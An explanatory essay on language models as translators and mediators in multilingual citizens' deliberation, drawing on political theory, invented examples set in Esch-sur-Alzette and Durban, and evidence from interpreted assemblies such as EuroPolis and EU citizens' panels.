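# Language models as mediators and translators in cross-cultural deliberation

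## Dialogue across languages and cultures, and the jobs given to a language model

Cross-cultural deliberation is discussion of a shared problem among people who differ in language, culture or both. Towns, parliaments and international bodies have long relied on human interpreters and mediators to make it possible. Recently, organisers and researchers have begun to use large language models for parts of that work. These are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. An AI mediator is a language model that takes in what participants say and produces summaries, joint statements or interventions meant to help them understand each other or agree.

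### Deliberation, public reason and intercultural dialogue

Deliberation is discussion in which people give each other reasons before a group decides something or states a view. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define it more loosely as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction in terms.

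An invented disagreement shows how deliberation differs from voting and bargaining. Esch-sur-Alzette, a town in Luxembourg, has a citizens' assembly, in which residents study a public question together and recommend an answer. The assembly works mainly in Luxembourgish, French, German and English and has added Turkish, Arabic and Portuguese, according to *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?*, an event page from DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies. Suppose the town proposes to let the cafés on a square put out tables until midnight. Marc, a member who speaks Luxembourgish, is in favour, and Emine, a member who speaks Turkish, is against. If the assembly only counts hands, that is voting, and neither of them has to explain anything. If Emine drops her objection in return for a playground, that is bargaining, and her reasons still don't matter. Deliberation starts when Marc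 asks why she objects and her answer could, at least in principle, change his mind.

In practice, people combine deliberation, bargaining and voting. Talk usually comes first, and a vote settles whatever conflict remains. Even Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose early work made consensus the goal of public debate, later accepted fair compromises and bargains where interests really conflict. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* illustrates the limits of bargaining and voting with a harder case, a decision to go to war, which nobody seriously proposed to settle by vote-trading or referendum.

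Bächtiger and colleagues also describe two changes in the deliberative ideal that bear on mach mediation. Theorists once asked participants for reasons of the kind expected in a seminar, but many now ask for "relevant considerations", which include personal testimony, storytelling and emotion, partly because marginalised groups often find these forms more accessible. The second change is that a good discussion may clarify a conflict of values without resolving it. A mediating system that favours tidy arguments and agreement therefore follows an ideal that much of the field has revised. The ideal that nobody should coerce anybody has not changed, though the same writers point out that power also operates through the language people have to speak.

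Public reason is a stricter idea, about justification. It is the ideal that people justify their shared rules by reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it between consent and truth: a rule does not pass merely because people happen to agree to it, nor merely because it is correct. In the influential version of the American philosopher John Rawls, reasonable persons offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others will. They also accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, because evidence is mixed, concepts are vague and lives differ. So when constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake, they argue from political ideas that belong to a liberal democratic culture, such as equal basic liberties, and leave contested doctrines aside. (Café tables would presumably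 escape the rule.)

The anthropologists Boutieri, Everett and Weiss (2025), in *Introduction*, object that liberal public reason is now packaged and taught abroad, and they point to programmes in post-war Iraq and Afghanistan that trained people in liberal habits of public speech. They also dispute Habermas's requirement that citizens put religious reasons into secular terms before those reasons shape coercive law, because it assumes that secular terms are neutral. The political philosopher James Tully argues in *Deparochializing Political Theory and Beyond* that if organisers set moral principles of political association as the agenda for a worldwide conversation, participants from other traditions must recast their concerns to fit a Western question. He calls the result "an assimilative monologue masquerading as a global dialogue".

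Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, ties public reason to a well-ordered constitutional democracy, so the objection applies more to those who export the idea than to Rawls himself. Dara Salam, in an article also titled *Public Reason*, goes further and argues that the idea can work in non-liberal and religious societies, with Muslim-majority countries as the main case, provided that a state may offer different justifications to different citizens. Salam concedes that this makes the idea less Rawlsian. The remaining objection is narrower and more useful for mediation, because it locates the harm in fixing the terms of a discussion before the other side has spoken. Tully does not object to moral standards that participants bring up themselves.

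The proposed alternative is intercultural dialogue, which here means exchange in which parties from different cultures work out shared terms together, with neither side's standard fixed in advance. The Council of Europe's 2008 definition, which Culturelink's *Announcement of New Publication* (2008) reproduces, is milder and describes an open and respectful exchange of views between people of different backgrounds. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh gives a reason to want more than that. According to Oxford University Press' *Key thinker*, he holds that any one culture expresses only a limited range of values and can learn from people who disagree with it. Tully asks participants to listen until each understands the others' concerns in the others' own terms, and describes this as a slow craft that takes generations to teach.

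Dialogue between cultures can impose one side's convictions on the other, even when it is meant to prevent that. *The Risks of Dialogue*, published by the Mediterranean policy institute IEMed, warns that a search for common ground among basic convictions requires somebody to change theirs, and that usually "one party's deepest convictions become the measure of common ground". A person or language model drafting a compromise between two cultures runs the same risk.

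### Why such dialogue stays small

The Council of Europe counts the ability to find a common language for cultural differences among the conditions of intercultural dialogue. When the parties also speak different languages, somebody has to interpret, and usually somebody has to mediate as well. Skilled interpreters and mediators are scarce and expensive. According to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a serious deliberative event needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and pay for participants, even when it is held in one language. These costs limit well-funded events to a few hundred people, and citizens' assemblies typically to between 50 and 200.

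Translation work grows quickly with the number of languages. DemocracyNext describes an EU citizens' panel with 150 members and 24 languages. Translating directly between every pair of those languages requires 552 directions of translation. Routing everything through English cuts that to 46, but remarks between two other languages must then be translated twice. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a 2021 assembly of 100 members from around the world, which took 68 hours over 11 weeks. Its breakout groups had four to six members, accompanied by community hosts, translators or both. It is hard to see how anyone could staff such groups for a hundred thousand people.

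Human interpreters are also imperfect. Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collect findings that interpreting makes a conversation slower and less spontaneous, and that interpreters tend to simplify and neutralise what people say. These changes may even calm a dispute. A machine should be compared with human interpreters as they are, or in many places with having no interpreter at all.

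The economic case for machines is that adding a participant takes computation but almost no human labour. Enríquez and colleagues add that the price of computation for work of equal quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. This supports a claim about cost, but doesn't show whether the extra participants still get dialogue.

### Four jobs and one quarrel about a square

"AI mediation" covers several tasks that can fail in different ways. The four that matter most here are translating, summarising, drafting a joint statement and facilitating the talk. Kalampokis and colleagues also list translation, summarisation, report drafting and moderation as separate services. A dialogue between Emine and Marc can involve all four tasks.

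Translation comes in two forms, machine translation of written text and machine interpreting of speech as it is spoken. Emine says in Turkish that there is no *huzur* left on the square in the evenings. The word covers peace, ease of mind and freedom from disturbance. A model might well choose the Luxembourgish *Rou*, which leans towards quiet. The error is slight, but Marc now hears a complaint about noise, when Emine meant that families like hers no longer feel at ease there. Marc replies that evening terraces are *gemittlech*, cosy in a sociable way. If the model translates this into Turkish as *rahat*, comfortable, it loses the sociability, which was most of his point.

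Such errors get worse when the word names a political idea. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, distinguishes three levels of adaptation: conveying the content of a sentence, following local conventions of genre and politeness, and representing political concepts as people in that place use them. Models commonly convey sentence content well but are far less reliable with concepts. The typical failure, which Zaghouani calls "concept collapse", is to treat two ideas as one because they look alike. A fluent translation can completely hide the difference between them. Fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for example, found that *demokaraasi* emphasises collective security and community solidarity over choice between candidates. Similarly, the Arabic *shura* (consultation) carries a religious and communal authority that "deliberation"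 lacks.

Emine has told a story about her father, who drank tea with his neighbours on that square for thirty years, and has said, as a reproach, that it would have been nice if someone had asked the neighbourhood. The model then produces the summary "participants disagree about evening noise, and one suggests further consultation." Every part of this has some basis in what she said, but it leaves out the story, which contained no proposal, and turns the reproach into a helpful suggestion. Zaghouani describes both problems: models take indirect speech literally, and systems designed for parliamentary debate misclassify oral testimony. With thousands of contributions the danger changes somewhat, since Enríquez and colleagues note that model summaries often underrepresent minority views. Polis, an online platform, condenses large numbers of opinions differently, by grouping participants according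 to their votes on one another's statements.

Consensus drafting means writing a statement that a whole group is likely to endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. For the square, a model might propose, "We want a lively square that is quiet after ten." Marc and Emine could both sign that, but whether they would then share a justification depends on an old dispute about public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a convergence view, on which a rule is justified if each person has sufficient reasons of their own for it. Consensus views require reasons that everybody could recognise. If the model adds "because residents have a right to sleep", it supplies a public-sounding reason that neither Marc nor Emine gave. The statement also leaves out Emine's question about who gets asked.

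Facilitating is the least visible job. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025) describes it as structuring the conversation, nudging participants and enforcing norms of discourse. The paper also raises the worry that AI systems favour Western norms of argument, while many deliberative traditions rest on individualistic, adversarial reasoning. A model might open by prompting each resident for a position and the best argument for it. It might then press Emine for evidence that families stay away, cut her story short at two minutes, and treat her silence after Marc's answer as assent. This is harder to detect than a bad translation, which can be checked against the recording, because there is no record of what she would have said under other rules.

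An error in one job can also carry into the others. If the summary, the draft and the facilitator's next question all start from a translation that turns *huzur* into noise, they will all repeat the mistake, and Marc, who doesn't know Turkish, cannot notice it. An invented case shows only that this can happen, and tests are needed to find out how often it does.

### How training leaves a default

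A human interpreter could make any of these mistakes, but a model's tendencies have a different source and recur in every discussion it translates or mediates.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. After enough repetition, the model reproduces patterns in that text, including what usually happens at a "consultation" and what sort of sentence counts as a reason. Most of the text is typically English. Zaghouani argues that when a concept differs between traditions, the model will tend to give it the meaning it has in the dominant language.

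The model is then tuned on human ratings. People compare or score its answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a mediator who names a disagreement bluntly, and three prefer one who raises it indirectly. A model tuned hard towards the highest average rating will be blunt with everyone nearly always, rather than seven times in ten, unless somebody instructs it otherwise. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that agreement with an average rater is not an adequate aim, and warns of "alignment-induced consensus". Zaghouani adds that such tuning can impose outside norms where the ratings have no local basis.

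The result is a cultural default, meaning the values, style and assumptions a model shows when nobody has asked for any in particular. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones, and auditors had begun to measure such leanings well before it appeared. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system used worldwide reproduces cultural hegemony at scale if it assumes a single moral doctrine. It proposes a model that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs between them. The mechanism these papers describe is plausible, but its effect may be weak in practice. Organisers can also instruct a model to keep indirect speech indirect, or to leave a story whole, and it may comply.

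This evidence goes out of date quickly. Most published studies tested models older than those in use in December 2026, and the newer models may score higher.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether language models can make dialogue across languages and cultures possible for more people than human interpreters and mediators can reach. The second is whether using the same model leads to homogenisation, in which separate groups reach more similar outcomes because of something they share and not because of their own reasons. For example, if a hundred towns discussed their squares through one model and all the resulting statements asked for quiet after ten, that could reflect either what the residents wanted or the model's cultural default.

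## What political theory asks of a translator and a mediator

Whether a dialogue run through a language model has worked depends on its goal, and organisers may have at least three different goals. Agreement means that the parties endorse the same rule or statement. Mutual understanding means that each side can say what the other thinks, and why, in terms the other side accepts. A fair hearing means that everybody affected could speak on equal terms and got a real answer.

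In the quarrel over café tables, Marc and Emine could get any one of these without the others. They could both sign a sentence about quiet after ten while Marc still believes that Emine dislikes noise, so an organiser who counts signatures measures only agreement. They could come to understand each other well and still disagree about the tables. Or the assembly could give Emine her full speaking time and a serious reply, and she could lose the vote without Marc understanding *huzur* any better.

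Theorists of cross-cultural dialogue differ considerably over which aim should come first, so they would ask different things of a mediator.

### Agreeing on the rule and not on the reason

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) imagines civilisations that agree on common norms of conduct while each justifies them from its own beliefs about God, human nature or the good. He borrows the idea from Rawls's "overlapping consensus" and finds it earlier in the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In 1949 Maritain was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only true one, but he thought he could still agree on the practical convictions with people who were just as certain of theirs.

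The distinction between a norm and its justification is harder to apply than it sounds, because a small change of wording can undo it. Compare "it is wrong to kill me" with "I have a right to life". Taylor points out that the second also makes the protection something the speaker owns, can help to enforce and can in principle waive. (Locke had to call some rights "inalienable" to rule out waiving them.) A translator who turns the first sentence into the second keeps the rule against killing but adds two legal powers, and perhaps a hint of the philosophy in which individuals come before society. The result reads well in English, so nobody is likely to question it.

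A mediator working to Taylor's standard would have to separate what each side wants people to do from why they should do it. Only the conduct belongs in the joint statement, and the mediator must check that both sides have the same conduct in mind. The mediator would fail by inventing a reason for that conduct or by writing a sentence too broad to forbid anything. Taylor discusses a proposal to make "human dignity" the universal value, to which the Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that dignity is a favourite term of Western philosophy. Onuma preferred the pursuit of "spiritual as well as material well-being", which Taylor suspects is too vague. Taylor isn't much troubled by the lack of a good term, because his consensus requires agreement only on norms of conduct and can leave deeper values to each party.

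Taylor's proposal also requires the consensus to be unforced. At the workshop where Taylor presented the paper, Donald Emmerson objected that the proposal assumes a liberal democratic setting, and that an authoritarian state leaves little room for reaching such a consensus. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) records the exchange. A model cannot solve this problem by drafting more skillfully. If participants sign because they fear what happens to people who refuse, the consensus is forced, and a model that works only from the transcript may not detect the fear.

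### Finding what does the same work in another tradition

Machine translation grew partly out of codebreaking. In a 1947 letter quoted in The Gradient's *Machine Translation Shifts Power*, the American scientist Warren Weaver imagined a Russian article as an English one "coded in some strange symbols", which he would then decode. If translation worked this way, a good enough decoder would produce mutual understanding as well as translated words.

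The philosopher and theologian Raimon Panikkar held nearly the opposite view. In *Is the Notion of Human Rights a Western Concept?* he writes, "Translations are more delicate than heart transplants." Somebody once asked him for the Sanskrit equivalents of twenty-five Latin words that supposedly sum up Western culture. He declined, on the grounds that the foundation of one culture need not be the foundation of another.

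He proposed to look instead for "homeomorphic equivalents", concepts that do corresponding work in different traditions. His example is Brahman and God, which differ in meaning but have comparable roles in their own traditions. On this approach, the first question is how another culture meets the need that human rights meet in the West. To begin by asking whether it has human rights is a mistake, because that assumes nobody can protect human dignity without them. A traditional Confucian might answer in terms of *li*, the proper forms of conduct between people. For classical India, Panikkar suggests *svadharma*, the order and duty inherent in each being. He adds that cultures don't fit into one-to-one correspondences, so even a good equivalent is only partial.

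Panikkar contrasts the individual, who is an isolated knot, with the person, who is the knot and the net around it: parents, children, friends, ancestors. His best illustration is a story about a Catholic missionary who had lived with an Asian tribe for over a year and thought some of its members were ready to convert. They declined because others in the tribe were not ready. He told them that they had a right to decide for themselves, and they replied that they had the right only if the whole tribe took the step. An organiser who has each participant press "agree" or "disagree" alone has already adopted the missionary's view that individuals should decide for themselves.

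A mediator following Panikkar would ask what people use a concept for and what would go wrong without it. It would then propose an equivalent, ask both sides to correct it, and report whatever did not match. It would fail if it presented a dictionary match as an equivalence, or asked every tradition a question that arises in only one of them. Boaventura de Sousa Santos extended the method in *Toward a Multicultural Conception of Human Rights* (1997), relating concerns about dignity in Western, Islamic and Hindu cultures.

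But two concepts can both serve to keep a society in order and still protect very different people. Under *svadharma*, a person's duties and rights depend on their place in the whole, and Panikkar cites the outcastes as proof that India betrayed its own ideal. He also thinks people today can accept neither rights that depend only on position nor rights that ignore it. A mediator who established only that two concepts serve the same function could leave the lowest-ranked people worse off, and those people may well be absent from the talks. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997), a response to Taylor, ends with the question of who the dialogue partners should be. Panikkar's method needs an answer to that question as much as Taylor's does.

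According to Oxford University Press's summary of his work, Bhikhu Parekh holds that members of a culture interpret it in different ways. A mediator therefore can't treat one speaker as the voice of a tradition. Parekh also wants the majority to change. He wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted in *Cultural Organisations and Intercultural Dialogue* (2011), that "we" cannot integrate "them" while "we" stay as we are; "we" must be "loosened up" to make a common space. When a minority practice offends the majority, his procedure begins with the values already built into the society's institutions. The minority explains why the practice matters to it, and the majority then has to examine and defend its own values.

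For a mediator, this means questioning both sides. Suppose the model asks Emine four times why the terraces bother her but never asks Marc why drinking on a public square until midnight should count as its normal use. Everyone might leave with an accurate picture of Emine's view, but by Parekh's standard the dialogue would still have failed. His theory gives less guidance on when to stop, which would frustrate a mediator with a deadline. According to a review of *Rethinking multiculturalism*, Parekh's main book on the subject, critics who want a straight path from first principles to the resolution of hard cases may also find it frustrating.

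### Conditions for a fair hearing

Habermas (1998) bases the validity of moral norms on the procedure of discussion, because he thinks moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation once people no longer share a God's-eye view. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a discussion that meets four conditions: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no outside or internal pressure decides their yes or no, so that only the better reason does. Actual discussions fall short of these conditions, but Habermas thinks that anyone who argues in earnest has to presuppose that they are met.

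Each condition sets a requirement for the translator. Leaving nobody out means covering the languages that affected people speak, including the small ones. An equal chance to contribute means that Emine doesn't lose her turn because the Turkish translation arrives eight seconds late. Sincerity requires that Emine's reproach reach Marc as a reproach, so that he can judge whether she means it. The last condition is the most demanding, because Marc's yes has to answer the claim that Emine made. If a mistranslation has replaced that claim with another, Marc has agreed to something she didn't say, even though nobody pressured him or lied.

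Habermas had little to say about translation. In *Translation as an Instrument for Multilingual Democracy*, the translation scholar Pym (2013) regrets that Habermas cared more about rationality and truth-telling than about managing several languages. Pym works out what Habermas's democratic ideal implies. If people who live under a law should be able to see themselves as its authors, they need to be able to read it, which translation can make possible. They also need to take part in making it, and Pym thinks they may have to learn another language to do so.

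### The argument for machine translation, premise by premise

Many people hope that machines will make language learning unnecessary. Luis Cabrera named this hope after the Babel fish in "Babel Fish Democracy?", a 2024 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*. In Douglas Adams's comic novels, the Babel fish is a small creature that lives in the ear and instantly translates every language. The argument for machine translation as a democratic tool has three premises: language barriers exclude people from democratic life, translation removes those barriers, and machines make translation affordable.

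The first premise is sound. In the United States, residents can sometimes request an interpreter for a public meeting. But New America's *Engaging Non-English Speakers for a More Equitable Democracy* reports that to do so they in effect have to find their way through the local government's bureaucracy in English, so the people who most need an interpreter are the least able to request one. People who don't speak the official language face similar barriers to legal and medical services.

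The second premise holds only in part, because language is one obstacle among several. *Chinese and Western Values*, an essay on method in cross-cultural dialogue, lists the dominance of English alongside the relation between the partners and their different historical memories. No translator can remove the last two. Translation may also let strangers follow each other's arguments without giving them any reason to accept being outvoted by one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas believed that democratic self-government needs a civic solidarity rooted in shared history and institutions, and he did not advocate global democracy in any strong sense.

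Translators also make choices that no standard of accuracy settles. The unlucky day is Friday the 13th in English-speaking countries, Friday the 17th in Italy and Tuesday the 13th in Spain. Cardiff University's *An Existentialist Challenge to the Babel Fish* (2025) uses this example to show that a translator must either keep the speaker's cultural reference or replace it with one from the listener's culture. The essay suggests letting listeners choose a setting, but two members of the same assembly might then hear different speeches. The Italian novelist Umberto Eco called translation a negotiation, in which the translator answers to author, reader and publisher at once. An essay in The Hedgehog Review reports how several chatbots of early 2025 translated the title of Eco's magazine column, "La Bustina di Minerva". They offered Minerva's sachet, pouch or notebook, and ChatGPT explained that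 the goddess carried such a pouch. Eco had meant a matchbook of the Minerva brand. Current models may well get this right. For a mediator, the invented explanation matters more than the wrong noun, because it would stop a listener from asking what the speaker meant.

The Cardiff essay argues that some linguistic injustice would remain even if translation were perfect. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs had compared a society that always uses one group's language to one in which members of the same caste must always bow. The essay accepts that universal translation earbuds would end this deference, since everyone could speak the language they prefer. But the earbuds would not restore a speaker's relation to her own words. A person's character in a language consists partly of her word choices, which others witness. If listeners only ever receive her ideas in other words, she ends up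 in what the essay calls "linguistic confinement". The essay also expects fewer people to learn languages, and some cultural stagnation as a result.

It is debatable how much this should worry an assembly. The essay argues from the experience of speaking a foreign language imperfectly and has no data on how people feel after months of translated talk. Emine would probably prefer a translated speech to sitting silent through a Luxembourgish one. Still, the objection has some force for testimony and storytelling, where much of the meaning depends on the wording. It is also a reason to prefer a mixed arrangement to relying entirely on devices. Pym notes that the Amish read the Bible in High German, speak Pennsylvania German among themselves and use English with outsiders, and he suspects that this arrangement may let them feel like authors of the law despite their distance from modern life.

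The affordability case for machine translation is strong for widely used languages. Election offices receive hundreds and sometimes thousands of pages to translate in a hurry, according to the Center for Civic Design's *Making sure the translation is right*, and even the vendors they hire use machine tools to meet deadlines. Choosing human translation can therefore already mean getting some machine translation. But the world has more than seven thousand languages. The Hedgehog Review describes a Meta system, released in 2023, that accepted about a hundred of them and produced speech in only thirty-odd. Coverage has been growing, but developers need text and recordings to train on, and thousands of languages have very little of either. Devices and connections also cost money. The Cardiff essay cites a figure of 67.5 per cent for the share of the world's population with internet access, and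 warns that a translator could connect the global elite and leave the poor further behind.

The argument therefore supports the claim that more people can follow and join a discussion when they have access to machines that handle their language well. This is one part of a fair hearing, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who join will understand each other.

### A shared sentence about *ubuntu*

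Suppose residents of Esch and of a township near Durban use one model to discuss how towns should look after old people. The Durban group speaks isiZulu and proposes that every care service must honour the *ubuntu* of those in its care. *Ubuntu* is the humanity that people have and show through their relations with others; a well-known saying holds that a person is a person through other people. The model translates the word as "human dignity" for the readers in Esch. Nearly everyone in both groups endorses the sentence.

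Translating *ubuntu* as "dignity" has some basis. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several of its judges invoked *ubuntu* and connected it with dignity. One could read the result as what Taylor hoped for, with each side supporting a common norm from its own tradition. One could also read it as what the French philosopher Jacques Rancière calls disagreement, in which two people both say "white" but mean different things by it. Doerr (2013) builds on Rancière's idea in *Between Habermas and Rancière* to develop a theory of political translation that addresses unequal power as well as unfamiliar words.

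Taylor wanted agreement on norms of conduct. "Honour their dignity" names a value, so the sentence isn't yet a consensus in his sense. Until somebody says what care staff must and must not do, the two groups have no rule to agree or disagree on.

A mediator could find out by describing concrete cases to both groups, using neither word. In one case, a carer leaves an old man unwashed for two days. Both groups condemn this, Esch because it degrades him and Durban because it also shames his family and the people who should have looked after him. They reach the same verdict for different reasons, as Taylor wanted. In another case, an 81-year-old woman of sound mind tells a nurse not to let her children know that she is dying. Most people in Esch say the nurse must keep quiet. Suppose most of the Durban group say the family has to know, because the illness is theirs too. Panikkar's remark that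 a person is also in her parents and children would explain that answer. The shared sentence would then have hidden a disagreement about confidentiality.

Another case tests Taylor's point about waiving. A resident says she is content to eat alone and that nobody needs to visit. If dignity works like a right, she can waive her claim to company. But if *ubuntu* places a duty on the people around her, she may not be able to release them from it on her own.

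These answers are invented, and real residents of either Durban or Esch might split evenly over the nurse, so the test needs a comparison. The mediator should put the same cases to two separate groups in Esch, both reading "human dignity" in their own language. If those groups disagree with each other as often as Esch disagrees with Durban, neither the translation nor the cultural difference is a good explanation for the disagreement with Durban. The choice of cases also matters, because a mediator who doesn't think to include the nurse won't discover the problem.

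Simpler checks are not enough. The endorsement rate is the same whether the groups agree on a rule or only on the wording of a sentence. Translating the statement back into isiZulu (round-tripping) catches a model that is inconsistent, but a model that always pairs *ubuntu* with "human dignity" will return the original word every time and pass. Asking each group to explain the other's reasons, and letting the other group judge the explanation, is more informative, but it tests mutual understanding. Two groups could do well on it and still want different things from the nurse.

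With the answers, a mediator could write down the rules that both groups accept, list confidentiality as unresolved, and leave *ubuntu* in the text with a short explanation. The statement would be longer and less quotable. Diplomats sometimes choose an ambiguous word on purpose, which can be a reasonable way to get on with other business, but both delegations then know what they have left open. In the invented case neither group knows, and there may be no interpreter in the room to tell them. Critics of making consensus the target for machines have particular reason to worry about this. If developers tune a drafting model for the highest endorsement, it becomes less likely to bring up the nurse, because the question would probably lower the endorsement.

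## Multilingual assemblies in practice, from interpreters to machines

The exchange between Esch and Durban is invented, but people who share no language have often deliberated together, usually with human interpreters. Their meetings set the standard for machines. They also help distinguish the difficulties caused by language from those that would remain even with perfect translation.

### Two deliberative polls

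In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in small moderated groups and question experts and politicians, and then survey them again. The first deliberative poll to cover the whole EU, Tomorrow's Europe, brought 362 people from all 27 member states to the European Parliament in Brussels for a weekend in October 2007. They spoke 22 languages, and interpreters translated simultaneously. Buonocore, in *Do you speak European?*, puts the cost at about €1.4 million.

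According to Open Society Foundations' *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement*, participants left much better informed, and people from newer and older member states, who had started with different opinions, tended to converge. Opinion also swung against enlarging the EU, which suggests that participants were not just being polite during their weekend in the European Parliament. James Fishkin, the American political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, concluded in *A visit to the Europe-wide public sphere* that Europe in microcosm can achieve mutual understanding. Neither source is independent, since Fishkin was assessing his own project and an Open Society body had helped to support the event. Converging opinions are also weak evidence of understanding, because a survey can show that Poles and Portuguese moved closer together on a question without showing whether either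 could explain the other's reasons.

More is known about Europolis, held in Brussels in May 2009, because researchers recorded and coded its discussions. Its 348 participants discussed immigration and climate change in 25 small groups. *Confronting European Diversity* (Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, 2014) reports that each group had two or three languages. In the survey afterwards, only 12 per cent said language had been a barrier to following the debate. Some 84 per cent felt that the others respected what they had to say, and 88 per cent agreed that participation in the small groups had been equal.

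To check such impressions from outside, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, coded 944 speeches from 13 of the groups. They used the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme derived from Habermas's discourse ethics. Coders rate how well a speaker connects reasons to a conclusion, from no justification to an in-depth treatment with several well-supported arguments. They also note appeals to the common good, respect for other people's arguments, respect for the group under discussion (here migrants), questions, and personal stories. Each participant's score on each item reflects their best performance across all their speeches.

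By that forgiving standard, 10 per cent of participants managed all six items, and almost 28 per cent combined sophisticated reasons with respectful listening. People who gave sophisticated reasons also tended to tell stories, which counts against treating a story as unnecessary to an argument, as the model did with the story of Emine's father and his tea.

Working-class participants from Southern Europe and from Central and Eastern Europe scored lower, but coming from one of these regions did not by itself lower a participant's score. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justification in the entire discussion. Gerber and colleagues suspect that inexperience with EU affairs explains this more than a different culture of speech does, but they cannot be sure.

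The index can miss translation errors because it measures the form of an argument. Coders worked from the original when people spoke English, French or German and from a translation otherwise. A statistical control for translated speeches made no significant difference, which is reassuring about the scores. But if an interpreter had turned *huzur* into "noise" in an otherwise well-argued speech, its score would not have changed.

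### Who spoke and who got an answer

Gerber (2014), in *Equal Partners in Dialogue?*, used a stopwatch to time speakers in the same 13 groups. In about an hour and a half of discussion, individual speaking time ranged from zero to 26.5 minutes. With other factors held constant, women spoke for 48.5 per cent less time than men. The estimated gap for people from Central and Eastern European member states was larger, at 54.3 per cent, but too uncertain to rely on.

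To see whose contributions others took up, she also counted how many group members had responded to each speaker at least once, neutrally or with respect. People who spoke more often got more responses (the correlation was 0.73). Working-class participants got 39 per cent fewer. Once they had spoken, women and citizens of newer member states did not clearly get fewer responses overall, although women did in the most nationally mixed groups. Men, middle- and upper-class participants and people from older member states tended to respond to people like themselves. In most groups, people on the margins also responded to these participants, which helped to keep them at the centre of the discussion.

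Most participants thought everyone had participated equally, but the recordings show that participation was unequal. This should lower confidence in any evaluation that relies on asking people afterwards whether the discussion was fair, as most evaluations of multilingual assemblies do.

Interpretation may have had little to do with these gaps. Gerber had no monolingual groups for comparison, and she cites a Danish deliberative poll from 2000, presumably held in one language, that also found inequalities by gender, age and education. Good translation, whether human or machine, cannot be expected to remove such inequalities.

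The moderator's language may have affected who spoke. Fiket and colleagues counted contributions by language in four groups, weighting for the number of speakers. In a group with an English-speaking moderator, the British and Irish members made 69 per cent of the contributions to the opening discussion. In another, with an Italian moderator, the Italians made 65 per cent and the Spaniards 12 per cent, and by the last session the Spaniards had stopped contributing. The other two groups had no lasting pattern of this kind. If the moderator's language is the cause, an AI facilitator that addresses everybody in their own language could remove the advantage. Four groups are too few to tell, as Fiket and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no comparable data from other events.

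### Twenty-four languages and an English master text

Since 2021 the EU has convened randomly selected citizens to deliberate in all 24 of its official languages. In late 2025 Hugh Pope, an adviser to DemocracyNext, observed a 150-member panel on fairness between generations, which met over three weekends, one of them online. In plenary sessions everyone could listen in their own language through headphones. For detailed work the panel split into 12 groups of about a dozen people, each group working in three or four languages. Assemblies held in one language normally reshuffle their groups so that members hear from more people. The EU panel kept the same groups throughout so that interpretation stayed manageable. Machine interpretation that handled every language well could make reshuffling practical.

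The interpreters Pope interviewed were enthusiastic. Fernanda Vila Kalbermatten, who works mainly between Spanish and English, said that the delay stops people from interrupting, so they have to hear a speaker out. Heidi Rannik, an Estonian interpreter, described participants searching the room for the booth with their language. By contrast, officials at expert meetings often struggle on in English for fear of embarrassment, even when interpreters are available. Vila Kalbermatten also thinks that no machine can sense the mood of a room or judge the emotional charge of a word. Interpreters have an obvious interest in that opinion, but they also have long experience of observing such meetings.

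A panel costs the EU about €1.5 million, or €10,000 per participant. The official in charge of logistics says that interpretation costs no more than items such as travel and accommodation. If that is right, replacing every interpreter with software would save at most about half the budget, because 150 people would still have to travel to Brussels. Most of the savings in the economic case for machines therefore depend on meeting online. Rannik found the online weekends much less lively. Participants needed a lot of prompting to speak, the sound failed, and discussing changes to a text with people one cannot see "doesn't really work".

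Observations from the Conference on the Future of Europe, which brought together panels of about 200 citizens in 2021 and 2022, are less favorable. For *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025), a single researcher sat in on one panel and five of its small groups, each with fifteen people and up to five languages. Speakers had to stay seated at their microphones and use their assigned language. When technical problems left a 77-year-old Hungarian man without interpretation, he sometimes tried talking directly to someone of another nationality, and a facilitator called him to order. At dinners and coffee breaks, which had no interpreters, people mostly gathered by language, and only those who spoke several languages moved between groups.

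The observer also describes a "flattening" of speech, in which an interpreter's even voice hides anger, sadness and sarcasm. Emine's reproach would probably have sounded to Marc like a mild remark. But the even voice also reduces the advantage of confident performers, an effect the article calls "equalization in boredom".

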